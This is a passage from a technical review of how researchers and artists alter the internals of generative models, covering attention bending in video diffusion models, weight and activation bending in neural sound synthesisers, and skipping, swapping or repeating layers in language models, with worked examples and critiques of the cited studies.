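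Placement also depends on self-attention, which selects among the candidate regions in Li and colleagues' analysis. Once the ball's position stabilizes in a few frames, the other frames align with it, even if the path is physically implausible. If a bent map pulls the horse to the right while self-attention keeps it consistent with regions on the left, it is unsurprising that the horse smears.

Cross-attention does influence where things appear, as Cole and Grierson say, but placement and appearance are not handled by separate components. Their tool can restrict a bend to certain words, steps or layers, but not to individual heads. Bending one layer therefore mixes the effects of heads that place the subject with those of heads that shape it.

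### Bending one word at a time

Bending only the main noun's map often left the video close to the unaltered version, even when the map changed drastically. Cole and Grierson suggest that the noun's meaning also influences the video in other ways. The text encoder processes the whole prompt, so the vectors for "galloping" and "field" may carry information about the horse. They also describe the model as "self-healing". Later components may compensate for the bend, but the sweep can't distinguish this from the effect of redundant information about the noun.

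A simpler explanation may be that the nouns had little weight. If "horse" accounts for only 10% of the weight at a position, removing it there changes only a tenth of the sum, and the other 511 columns remain. Cole and Grierson do not report how much weight the nouns had. It would also be useful to bend every word except "horse". If the horse then moved, the other tokens would have to carry information about its position.

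Reducing a word's weight can have a clearer effect than moving it. Using the live version of the tool, Cole and colleagues varied the strength of "purple tulip" between 0 and 1 in the prompt "a purple tulip flower". The flower's colour changed while the composition stayed the same. A flower still appeared, possibly because the word "flower" remained at full strength.

Redundancy among the heads probably explains less of the weak effect of bending a word in all of Wan's cross-attention heads. According to *Sparse-vDiT* (2025), skipping 6% of the attention heads in the video model CogVideoX1.5, or 3% in HunyuanVideo, barely reduces quality. So few dispensable heads cannot account for a weak effect when every cross-attention head is bent.

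### Early steps and middle layers

Bends in the first three of the ten denoising steps changed the layout more often than bends in the last three, which usually caused only small artefacts. The unaltered model also sets the layout early. Li and colleagues saw the ball's path settle within the first tenth of the process, and in *Attention of a Kiss* the composition was visible in the maps at step 2 of 15, while the video still looked like noise. The sweep didn't test the four middle steps separately, so it can't show when bends stop changing the layout.

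Cole and Grierson compared three groups of six layers and found that bending layers 13 to 18 had a stronger effect than bending layers 0 to 5 or 24 to 29. Bending all 30 layers had a much stronger effect than bending any one group, which is unsurprising because it alters five times as many layers. They did not test the other 12 layers separately.

The comparison may also underestimate how much the model relies on layers with flat maps, because scaling or sharpening a map that has the same value everywhere changes nothing. The first two layers may be an example, since the basketball stopped moving when Li and colleagues zeroed a group of heads that included many from those layers.

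The flatness of a map can also depend on the denoising step. In the earlier study, Cole and Grierson found that the maps of the first few layers were brighter near the end of denoising, while those of the last few were most active at the beginning. Bending only the early layers during early steps may therefore alter maps that are nearly flat.

Other interventions gave partly similar results for the middle layers. *TokenDial* (2026) describes a method that changes an attribute of a video by adding learned directions to the activations of the same Wan model. Using only the middle layers worked almost as well as using all of them, and much better than using only early or late ones. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) reports that swapping internal representations between runs of a video model strongly affected the outcome of a reasoning task at certain middle layers, such as layer 21.

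The layers rank differently when the goal is to control layout. *Latent Space Jam* (2026) describes a method that steers objects into chosen regions by optimising the representations in a few layers of a 40-layer video model. The method placed objects more accurately with layers from the first half of the network than with layers from the second, and the researchers settled on the first ten. How much a layer matters therefore depends on the operation and on what the researcher measures. The sweep's result holds for scaling and sharpening cross-attention maps, judged by how different the video looks.

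### Controls for the whole layer

In June 2026, Cole and colleagues released Real-Time AttentionBender, which extends the method to self-attention and the feed-forward part. It is a plugin for DayDream Scope, software for generating video live, and supports LongLive and Krea, two fast systems built on Wan. With LongLive it produces about 15 frames per second at 320 by 576 pixels on one graphics card, so the user sees the effect of moving a slider almost immediately.

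For both kinds of attention, the user can scale or add noise to the maps, the values or the output. Cross-attention also has the geometric operations and the choice of words. Some of the scaling controls may duplicate one another. If a slider multiplies the map by c after the softmax, without renormalisation, then

(cA)V = A(cV) = c(AV)

so scaling the map, the values or the attention output before its final projection gives the same result. A user who tries all three has then run one experiment three times. Noise is different, because random changes to the map and to the values do not have equivalent effects.

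Self-attention heads also have different functions. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) distinguishes spatial heads, which relate patches within a frame, from temporal heads, which link frames and carry information about motion. A slider for the whole layer changes both kinds at once.

In the feed-forward part of a layer, the user can change the inputs, the outputs, or any range of the hidden neurons. The smaller Wan model has 8,960 of these neurons in each of its 30 layers, or 268,800 in total. Cole and colleagues added the same amount of noise to all hidden neurons in the early, middle or late third of the network. The effects ranged from changes in coarse geometry to fine texture. The researchers also tripled the activations of different ranges of neurons in the first ten layers, and each range produced a different structure.

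Cole and colleagues say only that these results hint at what the regions do. As with the filters in StyleGAN2, noise added early passes through more of the network than noise added late. The same amount of noise may also be large relative to one layer's normal activations and small relative to another's. Cole and colleagues report no comparison between the ranges of neurons and random sets.

### Cached frames that mute a change

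In live generation, unlike in the 25-frame videos, frames generated before a bend can mute or override it. *Adapting VACE for Real-Time Autoregressive Video Diffusion* (2026) explains that systems such as LongLive and Krea generate a video in successive chunks and use causal attention, so a chunk cannot draw on later frames. To save time, they store the keys and values of earlier frames in a cache and reuse them. When the user moves a slider, the cache still holds keys and values from before the change, and the new frames draw on them through self-attention.

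A simplified calculation shows how this can mislead. Suppose a bend would raise some quantity in the video from 0 to 10 without a cache, but with the cache each new chunk takes 60% of its value from the previous one. The first chunk after the change reaches 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, the second reaches 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, and the third reaches 7.84. The same slider setting therefore produces three different results. A user who tries one layer after another may also mistake the first layer's growing effect for an effect of the second.

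The interface therefore has buttons to reset or disable the cache. Doing either makes the effect of a change easier to see, but Cole and colleagues note that it limits how long the video stays coherent. A short video with a fresh cache is better for explaining the model, because the bent and unaltered versions can then start from the same state.

The cache may also distort comparisons between layers. *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (2026) reports that, in a 30-layer model that generates video frame by frame, the deeper layers rely much less on earlier frames. The researchers blocked the last five layers from using the cache and concluded that these layers largely do not need it. If LongLive behaves similarly, old frames will interfere less directly with a bend in a late layer than with one in an early layer. The late layer would then respond faster to the slider,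 and a user could easily mistake the faster response for greater influence on the video.

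## Bending sound models, and learning by hand as explanation

Broad and colleagues' filters for StyleGAN2 treat each activation map as a small picture. Many sound models have no such maps, so musicians who took up network bending needed different operations. They also began to bend models live, with knobs and sliders, and to change weights as well as activations. People who work this way acquire a feel for the model, which some artists and researchers regard as a kind of explanation.

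### A synthesiser without activation maps

Broad and colleagues' own experiment with sound avoided the problem by using a model trained on spectrograms, pictures of sound with time along one axis and pitch along the other. In *Network Bending Neural Vocoders* (2020), McCallum and Yee-King instead bent a network built with DDSP, a software library from Google's Magenta project. They trained it on about 12 minutes of unaccompanied singing by Whitney Houston. A program measures the pitch and loudness of a recording 250 times a second, and the network turns these measurements into settings for a bank of 101 oscillators and a noise filter, which produce the sound.

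Pitch and loudness pass through fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every input, then a recurrent layer, which carries information from one moment to the next, and then more fully connected layers. For a four-second block of sound, the activations of a layer with 512 units form a table with one row per unit and 1,000 columns, one per moment. The order of the rows is arbitrary, unlike in a picture. Rotating the table by 90 degrees would spread a single moment across the whole four seconds.

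McCallum and Yee-King therefore expected rotation and reflection to smear the timing that the recurrent layer needs, so they left both out. They argue this from the shape of the data and don't report trying either one. Yee-King and McCallum (2021) added a threshold in a fuller account, *Studio report*.

| Operation | On StyleGAN2's maps | On the synthesiser |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets the map to zero | Kept |
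| Inversion | Replaces x with 1 − x | Kept |
| Threshold | Gives 1 or 0 | Kept, but gives the largest or smallest activation |
| Translation | Moves the pattern within the map | Changed: passes each unit's signal to another unit |
| Rotation, reflection | Turn or mirror the map | Left out |
| Oscillation | Not used | New: adds a sine wave over time |

The new operation replaces the activation a_t at time t with

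a_t + d · sin(2πft)

where f is the frequency of the wave and d is its depth. Electronic musicians know this device as a low-frequency oscillator. When McCallum and Yee-King raised f steadily, the sound changed faster and faster in step with it. Translation keeps the timing intact too, but it gives each unit's signal to the outgoing weights of an unrelated unit, so it is closer to scrambling the layer than to moving anything.

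### What the synthesiser's wiring explains

Zeroing a random 65% of the units in the first fully connected layer gave a subtle vibrato, and zeroing 95% gave a strong one. Yee-King and McCallum were probably hearing a wobble in loudness rather than the wobble in pitch that vibrato usually means. In the published design of DDSP, the measured pitch goes straight to the oscillators, and the network only sets how loud the sound and each of its harmonics are. This would also explain why the input pitch often remained audible after very destructive bends. The pitch bypasses the bent layers, so its survival is not evidence that the network is robust.

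Bends in the recurrent layer had little audible effect. This may be because the published design joins the layer's output to its input signals and passes both to the last layers. Pitch and loudness can therefore bypass the bend, much as information bypasses the middle of a U-Net through its skip connections. The small effect doesn't necessarily mean that the network hardly uses its memory.

The synthesiser's late layers were more sensitive than its early ones. McCallum and Yee-King used a depth of about 2.5 for the sine wave in the first fully connected layer, but only 0.2 after the recurrent layer, because larger values there drowned the sound in noise. This differs from StyleGAN2 trained on faces, where bending the first few layers caused the most drastic changes.

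### Turning weights instead of activations

Manz and Grierson (2025), in *Brave*, put network bending into a standalone instrument that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The instrument uses RAVE, an autoencoder for sound that has 17.6 million trainable parameters, according to *Designing Neural Synthesizers for Low-Latency Interaction* (2025). One knob selects a layer and another multiplies all its weights by a factor. The touchscreen shows the weights as a curve, and two more knobs shift the curve sideways or up and down. In a model of the darbouka, a goblet-shaped drum, raising the first layer's biases by 0.47 shortened the ringing after each hit.

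An activation is computed for one moment of the sound, and changing it affects every unit that takes it as input. Changing a weight alters only one connection, but a convolutional layer like RAVE's reuses that weight at every moment, so the change affects the sound for as long as it stays in place. The size of the effect also depends on the input. If the incoming activation is a, raising the weight by d adds d·a, which is zero when a is zero.

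Changing the incoming weights can also make a silent unit active. The second hidden unit of the small network described earlier has incoming weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. The table gives its activation under different changes.

| Input | Normal | Activation doubled | Both weights doubled | Bias raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

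On the input (1, 1), the unit outputs zero, so doubling its activation changes nothing. Doubling its incoming weights makes the output nonzero, because the bias that normally holds it at zero has stayed the same. Changing incoming weights therefore alters which inputs a unit responds to, as well as how strongly it responds. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the unit has become a different detector. Altering only the activation shows how later layers react when a familiar unit's output is stronger or weaker than usual.

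Shifting the whole curve of weights upwards is harder still to interpret. If a unit has inputs x_j, weights w_j and bias b, adding d to every weight gives

Σ_j (w_j + d)x_j + b = Σ_j w_j x_j + b + d Σ_j x_j

Every unit in the layer receives the same extra amount, d times the sum of its inputs, regardless of its weights. A striking sound from this knob may be due more to how later layers respond to a signal common to all units than to anything the layer learned in training.

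### The Bending Log

Brave runs on software by Błażej Kotowski. He later made a tool with Frederic Font that also changes weights and biases while the model is producing sound. Kotowski and Font treat instability and breakdown as material for composition. They record their interventions in a Bending Log so they can reuse them in other performances and on other models. IRCAM, the music research institute in Paris, has its own tool, TorchBend, which is inspired by circuit bending.

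Such a record is more useful for explanation than the memory of a good sound, because other people can repeat the change and check what it does. Reusing an entry on a second model is a stricter test, and the outcome depends on how the two models are related. Suppose we swap the two hidden units of the small network, together with all their weights. The outputs stay the same, but the entry "double the weights of unit 2" now affects the other unit. We have no reason to expect two models that started training from different random weights to have the same function in the same place.

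The units of the second model probably still correspond to those of the first if it began as a copy. If an entry has the same effect on unrelated models, the cause is more likely something they share by design, such as the depth of the layer. Kotowski and Font's experiment in "network blending", which combines corresponding parameters of different models, has the same problem.

### A learned bend with a check on the result

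Musicians have also trained a network to do the bending, as Aldegheri, Rogalska and colleagues did for pictures of butterflies. Meyer, Grierson and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Novelification*, train a small network N that replaces a RAVE code x with a contrasting code N(x). Four training goals push the new code away from the original, from the codes of other sounds, from other new codes, and from the code for silence. A fifth goal rewards stability:

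stability = −MSE(N(x), E(D(N(x))))

Here D decodes a code into sound, E encodes that sound again, and MSE is the mean squared difference. If the code (3, 1) comes back unchanged, the stability is 0, the best possible value. If it comes back as (1, 1), the stability is −(4 + 0)/2 = −2.

Most bends described so far include no check of this kind. Such a check discourages codes that the model can't reproduce, which often give only noise. It doesn't guarantee that a code is natural, since a code that never arises from a real recording might still pass the round trip.

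### Explanation as practical knowledge

Research on explainable AI usually tries to describe how a system works or why it gave a particular output. In *XAIxArts Manifesto*, Bryan-Kinns, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object that these explanations mostly serve engineering and productivity. The manifesto, which Broad co-wrote, grew out of a 2024 workshop with 39 participants. It calls for explainable AI for the arts, with research based on first-person accounts of artistic work, and with hacking and glitches that expose how a system operates.

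Abuzuraiq and Pasquier explain how such knowledge develops by drawing on Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), which describes how professionals think while they work. In what Schön calls reflection-in-action, a designer tries something, notices how the material responds, and adjusts the next move. Much of the resulting knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to put it fully into words. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier fear that the steady release of new models hinders this kind of learning, because users keep sampling different models and never get to know one well.

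Cole and his colleagues call the goal "material intimacy", a "near-mechanistic feel" for how layers and neurons shape a video. They think live control strengthens it because the user sees the effect at once. Cole and Grierson contrast this with writing prompts, which they regard as an indirect way of making requests.

There is a good argument for counting learning by hand as explanation. Someone who turns up a certain layer and hears a drum ring for longer has learned about cause and effect by intervening. They couldn't have learned this from writing prompts alone or from a diagram of the network.

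### Agency and truth

Critics can object that such a feel is private and tied to one model, and that people rarely test it. Zheng, Xambó Sedó and Bryan-Kinns (2026) accept part of this objection in *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency*, where they describe tacit understanding as attached to a particular maker and material. Their tool, Latent Terrain, lets musicians move through the codes of a sound model without altering its layers. To make the knowledge less private, they publish tutorials and example projects, and they encourage artists to develop shared words for their techniques.

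However, people can share a belief that is false, and even experienced people can misread a bend. Cole and Grierson compared thousands of videos and still drew a conclusion from the vertical flip that it could not have tested.

Defenders reply that a full account of the mechanism was never the aim. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier value explainability to the extent that it helps artists get the results they want. Cole and Grierson want to judge an explanation by whether it supports an artist's agency and reflection, as well as by how closely it matches a single correct account.

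This is a fair defence of a bending tool as an instrument, since a violinist can play superbly with a mistaken theory of how the strings vibrate. But the same papers also make claims about the models. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier write that artists can learn how each component influences the output, and that good work often requires some theoretical understanding of the parts. These claims are true or false whether or not believing them helps the artist. An artist who wrongly thinks that a layer controls the eyes may still make excellent portraits with it, so evidence that a tool increases agency doesn't show whether its users understand the network.

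### What users have reported

Manz and Grierson tested Brave with six people over two weeks. Each received an introduction, played the instrument through headphones and answered open questions. All six rated their technical proficiency as advanced or expert and had at least intermediate knowledge of machine learning, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

Some of them noticed regularities. One heard the same rhythmic "half step" whenever they shifted the weights of layer 17 up or down. Another worked through the layers systematically, drawing shapes on the touchscreen and listening to the result. Two found the layers with fewer dimensions easier to control or more contained in their effects, and one said they had quickly worked out what everything did.

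Participants also felt "lost" in the network, because the instrument didn't show which layer they were changing. Several mistook the curve of weights for a sound wave. The knobs caused confusion too, because each one started again from the original weights, discarding earlier changes. A player who believed that two changes had added up would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the sound. Manz and Grierson did not test whether the regularities held for other sounds or whether the participants could predict anything.

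The evidence for related tools is of a similar kind.

| Tool | Who used it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Yee-King and McCallum's synthesiser | One composer, with the developers | Settings files were unfamiliar, so the developers added sliders and live sound |
| Latent Terrain | Four artists | They learned by trial and error, and some uncertainty remained |
| Latent Novelification | The developers, with one musician | It helped them make sounds they preferred for a composition |
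| AttentionBender | Its two developers | They gained a practical feel for one video model |
| Real-Time AttentionBender | Its developers | Early trials gave varied and expressive results |

Nico García-Peguinho, one of the four artists in Zheng and colleagues' project, found neural synthesis less intuitive than ordinary oscillators. Jiatong Liu described learning to handle unpredictability without removing it. These remarks describe skill in working with a model, which is what defenders of practical knowledge mean, but neither is a claim about what a component does.

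Several developers say the main studies are still to come. Cole and colleagues plan formal user studies with working media artists. Manz and Grierson recommend more rounds of testing with quantitative data. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier report no user study of their plugin and hope to build a community of artists who share recipes and reflections.

Workshops are spreading model bending. Kotowski's workshop, which the *ICLC 2025 Catalogue* describes as "anti-theoretical", invited people without deep technical expertise to bend small networks trained on their own recordings. Metacreation's *2026 Online Workshop Series* (2026) offers artists a guided session on bending image models. ACM Creativity and Cognition's *Into the Hidden Layers* (2026) invited interpretability researchers and designers to treat hidden layers as material they can manipulate directly. Attendance at these workshops shows interest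 in bending but doesn't measure what participants learned about a network.

### A test of prediction

If practical knowledge of a model is real, people who have it should be able to predict what a new bend will do. Researchers could test this with 90 musicians who have never used the model, assigned at random to three groups. The first group bends the model freely for two hours. Each person in the second group hears the sounds that one member of the first group made and sees the settings, but can't choose them. The third group plays the model without bending it and reads a one-page summary of the known effects of bending.

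Everyone then answers the same 40 questions. In each one, the participant hears an unaltered sound, is told the layer, operation and strength of a bend that nobody in the study has tried, and picks the result from four bent sounds. Someone who guessed would get 10 right on average, and would get 15 or more only about one time in 20.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether choosing the bends matters or hearing the results is enough. The third group would test whether the knowledge is tacit. If reading one page works just as well, people can put the useful part of that knowledge into words.

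The wrong answers need careful design, because if all four sounds come from different operations, a participant can answer correctly just by knowing that thresholds sound noisy, without knowing anything about the layers. Some questions should therefore offer four sounds made by applying the same operation to different layers. Others should use a second model with the same design, trained separately on the same recordings, to test how much of the skill depends on one set of weights. The half step at layer 17 would make a good question of this kind.

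Even a high score would show only that people can predict how the model responds to bending. Researchers could test whether people have also learned what its parts do in normal use by playing them two ordinary recordings and asking which one activates a given group of units more strongly in the unaltered network. Researchers can measure the correct answer directly. Someone might predict new bends very well and still do no better than chance on this question.

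## Skipping, swapping and repeating the layers of language models

Bypassing the layers of an image generator one at a time showed that a few matter far more than the rest. Researchers have tried many more kinds of rerouting on language models, which often still work when layers are missing or out of order. Some take this to mean that the layers are redundant. Other researchers run layers twice, hoping to make a model reason better.

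### How the residual stream absorbs a missing layer

If x is the residual stream before two neighbouring layers, and g₁ and g₂ are what the layers add to it, the stream afterwards is

x + g₁(x) + g₂(x + g₁(x))

Removing the first layer gives an output of x + g₂(x). Swapping the two layers gives x + g₂(x) + g₁(x + g₂(x)), which still has a term from each layer. Each term changes only as much as one layer's output affects the other's.

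Suppose the stream is the single number 100, the first layer adds 2% of whatever it receives, and the second adds 3. Running the layers in order gives 105, swapping them gives 105.06, and skipping the first gives 103. In a network without a residual stream, each layer would pass on only its own output, so skipping the first layer would change the second layer's input from 2 to 100.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the first few layers also add to the stream, and skipping them ruins the model. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) offer the residual connections only as a hypothesis, and suggest repeating their experiments on models without these connections.

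### Six ways to reroute Llama 2

Sun and colleagues worked mainly with Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older model with 24. They tested Llama on five benchmarks covering science questions, common sense, pronouns, word prediction and mathematical word problems. They rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the intact model's performance, then took the median.

Skipping one middle layer or swapping it with its neighbour did little harm. The researchers then rerouted larger and larger groups of middle layers. The table lists the reroutings from least to most harmful.

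| Rerouting | What happens to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All run side by side on the same input, and their average output goes through them again, three times in all |
| Random order | Each runs once, in a shuffled order |
| Reverse order | Each runs once, from last to first |
| Parallel | All run side by side once, and their average output goes on |
| Skip | None of them runs |
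| Centre layer repeated | Copies of the layer at the centre replace all the others |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation but do different things with it. Running these layers in shuffled or reversed order worked better than skipping them, so they must add something useful even when out of order. Replacing them with copies of the centre layer quickly reduced the model to guessing, which would not happen if they all did the same thing.

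That collapse shows that the layers differ, but it probably exaggerates how much. A repeated layer keeps pushing the stream in similar directions. Sun and colleagues found that the copies moved the activations further and further from their usual range, which skipping did not do. They also found that the activations of different middle layers have high cosine similarity, meaning they point in similar directions. This is weaker evidence for a shared representation than the rerouting, because most of the stream carries over from one layer to the next anyway.

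The results for parallel layers may have a simpler cause than the one Sun and colleagues suggest. They compare the layers to painters who share a canvas, one of whom adds wheels only once there is a car. Looping would help because it gives such layers a second chance. But running M layers side by side and averaging the outputs gives

x + (1/M) Σᵢ gᵢ(x)

If ten layers would each add 1 to some number in the stream, running them in turn adds 10, while averaging their outputs adds only 1, so it would take ten passes to make up the difference. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. Adding the outputs instead of averaging them would show how much of the benefit of looping comes from making up for the smaller change.

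Layer order mattered most for mathematics and science questions. In one word problem, Llama with parallel layers set up the right calculation but gave 3 × 16.50 as 50.50. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that some step-by-step reasoning happens within a single pass through the layers. The mathematics problems also require long written answers, in which one wrong digit makes the result wrong, but this doesn't explain the decline on the science questions, which are multiple choice.

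The broad pattern also held in Mistral-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was more sensitive, particularly to changes in layer order. The performance of Llama models with 13 and 70 billion parameters declined about as fast as that of the smallest one when the researchers skipped the same share of layers.

### Replacement, interchange and deletion

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) showed that different tests of whether two layers are equivalent can give different results. Deletion removes a layer. Replacement overwrites one layer's weights with a copy of another's, so the copied layer runs twice and the overwritten one doesn't run at all. Interchange swaps the positions of the two layers, so each still runs once.

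Garcia measures the effect of a swap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which compares the model's probabilities for the next word before and after the change:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

Here p(y) is the probability the intact model gives the word y, and q(y) is the probability after the change. The KL is 0 if the change leaves every probability the same. If a model gives two words probabilities of 80% and 20%, and a swap changes them to 60% and 40%, the KL is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09.

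The swap-KL distances between layers i and j are then

replacement(i, j) = max(E[KL(p ‖ p_i←j)], E[KL(p ‖ p_j←i)])

interchange(i, j) = E[KL(p ‖ p_i↔j)]

where E is the average over a set of prompts, i←j means that a copy of layer j takes the place of layer i, and i↔j means that the two change places. Replacement has two directions, and the formula takes the worse one. Garcia counts two layers as conditionally similar if the distance is below 0.10, and as strongly similar if it is below 0.05.

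GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and 98 of the 276 possible pairs had a replacement distance below 0.10. The closest pair, layers 4 and 5 (counting from 0), scored 0.036. The first two layers scored 2.60, so a copy of either one is no substitute for the other, even though they are neighbours.

Results for the closest pair, layers 4 and 5, also depended heavily on the test. Deleting layer 5 raised the model's perplexity by about 5%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A value of 12 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely words. Merging layers 4 and 5 by averaging their weights raised perplexity by 677%. Two layers can compute nearly the same thing with their hidden units in a different order, in which case averaging mixes the weights of unrelated units.

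Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 36 layers, gave different results. Of the 102 pairs of layers at most three positions apart, 18 had an interchange distance below 0.10, but none had a replacement distance that low. Garcia then used several measures to choose one layer to delete. One of them, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the activations of layers without changing the model.

| How Garcia chose the layer | Layer deleted | Rise in perplexity |
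|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 17 | 2.5% |
| At random | 10 | 6.6% |
| Similar activations (CKA) | 7 | 9.6% |
| Replacement | 32 | 11.2% |

Similarity between activations, as measured by CKA, was thus a poor guide to which layer the model could do without. This result does not necessarily extend to other measures based on activations. One that scores how much a layer changes its input also selected layer 17, as did a method that tries out deletions directly.

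The poor result for replacement must come partly from how Garcia turned scores for pairs into a choice of one layer. By the replacement test, the closest pair in Qwen3-8B was layers 15 and 17, but the procedure deleted layer 32. Deleting layer 17 would have done the same 2.5% damage as deleting the layer chosen by interchange. Across all the neighbouring pairs tested, replacement distance predicted the damage from deletion better than interchange distance did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 against 0.62. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation for replacement was −0.23, which means that deleting layers from closer pairs did slightly more damage, though Garcia interprets it the opposite way.

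The advantage of interchange also does not carry over to every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Garcia used the interchange test to choose layers 24 to 26 for deletion, which raised perplexity by 40.3%, and the replacement test to choose layers 9 to 11, which raised it by 39.1%. Deleting three layers at random raised it by 40.4%, so neither test helped in choosing which three layers to delete.

Deletions can also interact. In GPT-2 Medium, deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which adds up to 17%, but deleting all three together raised it by 22.3%. A layer the model can do without may matter more once another is gone.

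The difference between replacement and interchange seems to grow during training. Garcia compared saved versions of Pythia-410M and found that the average gap between the two distances for neighbouring layers rose from 0.035 before training to 0.263 at the end. Training may make each layer do something its neighbour can't, while their order remains fairly unimportant.

### Layers that can change places but not stand in for each other

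Simple arithmetic is enough to show why the tests disagree. In the table, two layers act one after the other on the number 1.

| First layer, second layer | Normal | Interchanged | Second replaced by a copy of the first | Second deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2, add 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Add 3, add 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Add 3, add 0.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 7 | 4 |
| Add 2, double | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
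| Double, triple | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

If each layer just added a fixed number to its input, swapping a layer that adds 2 with one that adds 5 wouldn't change the total, but replacing either with a copy of the other would. Two layers that both add 3 can replace each other, but deleting one lowers the total by 3. Deleting a layer that adds 0.1 has little effect, but replacing it with a copy of a neighbour that adds a much larger number does a lot of damage.

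A layer can be redundant by one test and not by another, so calling it redundant is clear only if we name the test. Deleting a layer shows whether the model can work without it. Replacing it with another layer shows whether that layer can perform the same function. Swapping layers shows whether their order matters, and running them in parallel shows whether they depend on each other's output.

The table is also relevant to Garcia's explanation of why the effect of swapping two layers should predict the effect of deleting one. Garcia argues that if two layers can be swapped, neither one's contribution depends much on the other, so deleting the weaker one should do little damage. But the weaker layer may still have a large effect, like the one that adds 2 in the first row. Some layers can also be swapped even though their contributions depend heavily on each other. For example, tripling an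 input of 1 adds 2, but doubling it first makes the tripling add 4, and the result is 6 in either order. Garcia does not claim to have proved the link, and relies instead on the measured damage from deletions.

### Running the same layers twice

Repeating a block of layers tests what a second pass through the block does to the result. When Sun and colleagues ran middle layers of Llama2-7B two or three times, the model performed worse than normal. But Ng made a version of Qwen2-72B that ran seven middle layers twice, and it reached the top of a public leaderboard in mid-2024 without any retraining. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng (2026) then searched for blocks worth repeating in the newer Qwen3.5-27B.

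Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found that plain repetition usually makes a model worse. Let a block turn x into x + F(x), where F(x) is everything its layers add. Running it twice adds F roughly twice, which later layers have never encountered in training. Chen and colleagues therefore split the normal update into K smaller steps:

x_next = x + F(x) / K

Suppose F adds 4 when the stream is at 10, 3.5 at 12, and 3 at 14. Starting from 10, a normal pass gives 14, and two plain passes give 17. Two half-steps give 10 + 2 = 12 and then 12 + 1.75 = 13.75, which is close to the normal result. The recommended version also mixes in the output of an ordinary pass, which keeps the result even closer to normal.

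Chen and colleagues justify damped repetition by treating a transformer as a rough approximation to a continuous process, which smaller steps follow more accurately. But training adjusted the weights for one full step, and the later layers learned to work with its result, so solving the continuous equation more accurately need not improve the model. Damped repetition is also a much smaller change than a full second pass, so its success is weak evidence about whether a second pass would help.

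The position and size of the block also matter. In a Qwen3 model with 28 layers, repeating layers 12 to 15 in damped form raised the average score on 16 tasks by 0.55 points. Repeating layers 11 to 16 lowered it by 0.82, and repeating all 28 lowered it by 27.73.

Two other papers from 2026 also report benefits from repeating layers. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* reports "modest but consistent" gains from doing so with similar damping. *From Growing to Looping* reports that repeating middle blocks consistently helped models that had gained extra layers during training. This result may not hold for models whose number of layers stayed fixed during training.

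### What remains of the gains

Some of the largest gains were measured on very small sets of questions. In *CircuitProbe*, Panuganti (2026) repeated a block of three early layers in Mistral-7B, and the model's score on a reasoning test rose from 29.4% to 70.6%. These percentages fit a test of 17 questions, with 5 answered correctly before the change and 12 after. The table compares the best results with those of a stricter test.

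| Source | Best result | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Ng | +0.24 on two scores added together, from 16 questions each | +0.13, from 120 and 139 questions |
| Panuganti | +41.2 points for Mistral-7B | −5.6 points, on 250 questions |
| Chen and colleagues | +2.64 points, for Qwen3-4B | At most +1.14 points, for a larger Qwen3 model with settings fixed in advance |

Trying thousands of blocks on a few questions and keeping the best partly selects for luck. Ng reduced this problem by retesting 397 of the candidates on larger sets of questions, though choosing the winner from the new scores still leaves some room for luck. Chen and colleagues say they did not tune their method for individual benchmarks, but their main table shows the best configuration for each family of models. In the check with fixed settings, all eight accuracy scores rose, most by less than a point.

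Panuganti also found that repetition helped models with up to 3 billion parameters and hurt two with about 7 billion. The gains in the smaller models ranged from 0.4 points, or one question out of 250, to 10 points.

In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) ran a quarter of Qwen3-8B's layers twice without retraining the model. The model's score on a set of mathematical word problems rose from 89.4% to 91.4%, and its score on harder problems rose from 76.0% to 76.6%. Neither gain was statistically significant, and each word took 1.25 times as much computation. The ordinary Qwen3-14B scored 80.2% on the harder problems and took about a third longer than the looped model.

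The researchers also trained loops into several Qwen3.5 models and compared each with a copy that had the same training but no loop. Only the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, clearly benefited, going from 44.2% to 48.3%. The training changed the weights, so this result doesn't show that repeating the original layers would have helped.

### A separate route for every question

If different questions need different routes through the layers, looking for one fixed block may be a mistake. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) re-examined PoLar, an earlier system that skips some layers and repeats others depending on the question. They confirmed that a search could find routes that corrected many wrong answers. Repeating layers worked better than skipping them, and combining the two worked best.

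However, the search uses the correct answer to decide whether a route has succeeded. If each route picked one of four answers at random, 20 routes would include a correct one 99.7% of the time. The search corrected near misses about 1.5 times as often as answers that were far off, so the results aren't pure chance. But undoing one change in a successful route usually brought the wrong answer back. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the routes depended on the position of the right answer in the list instead of its content.

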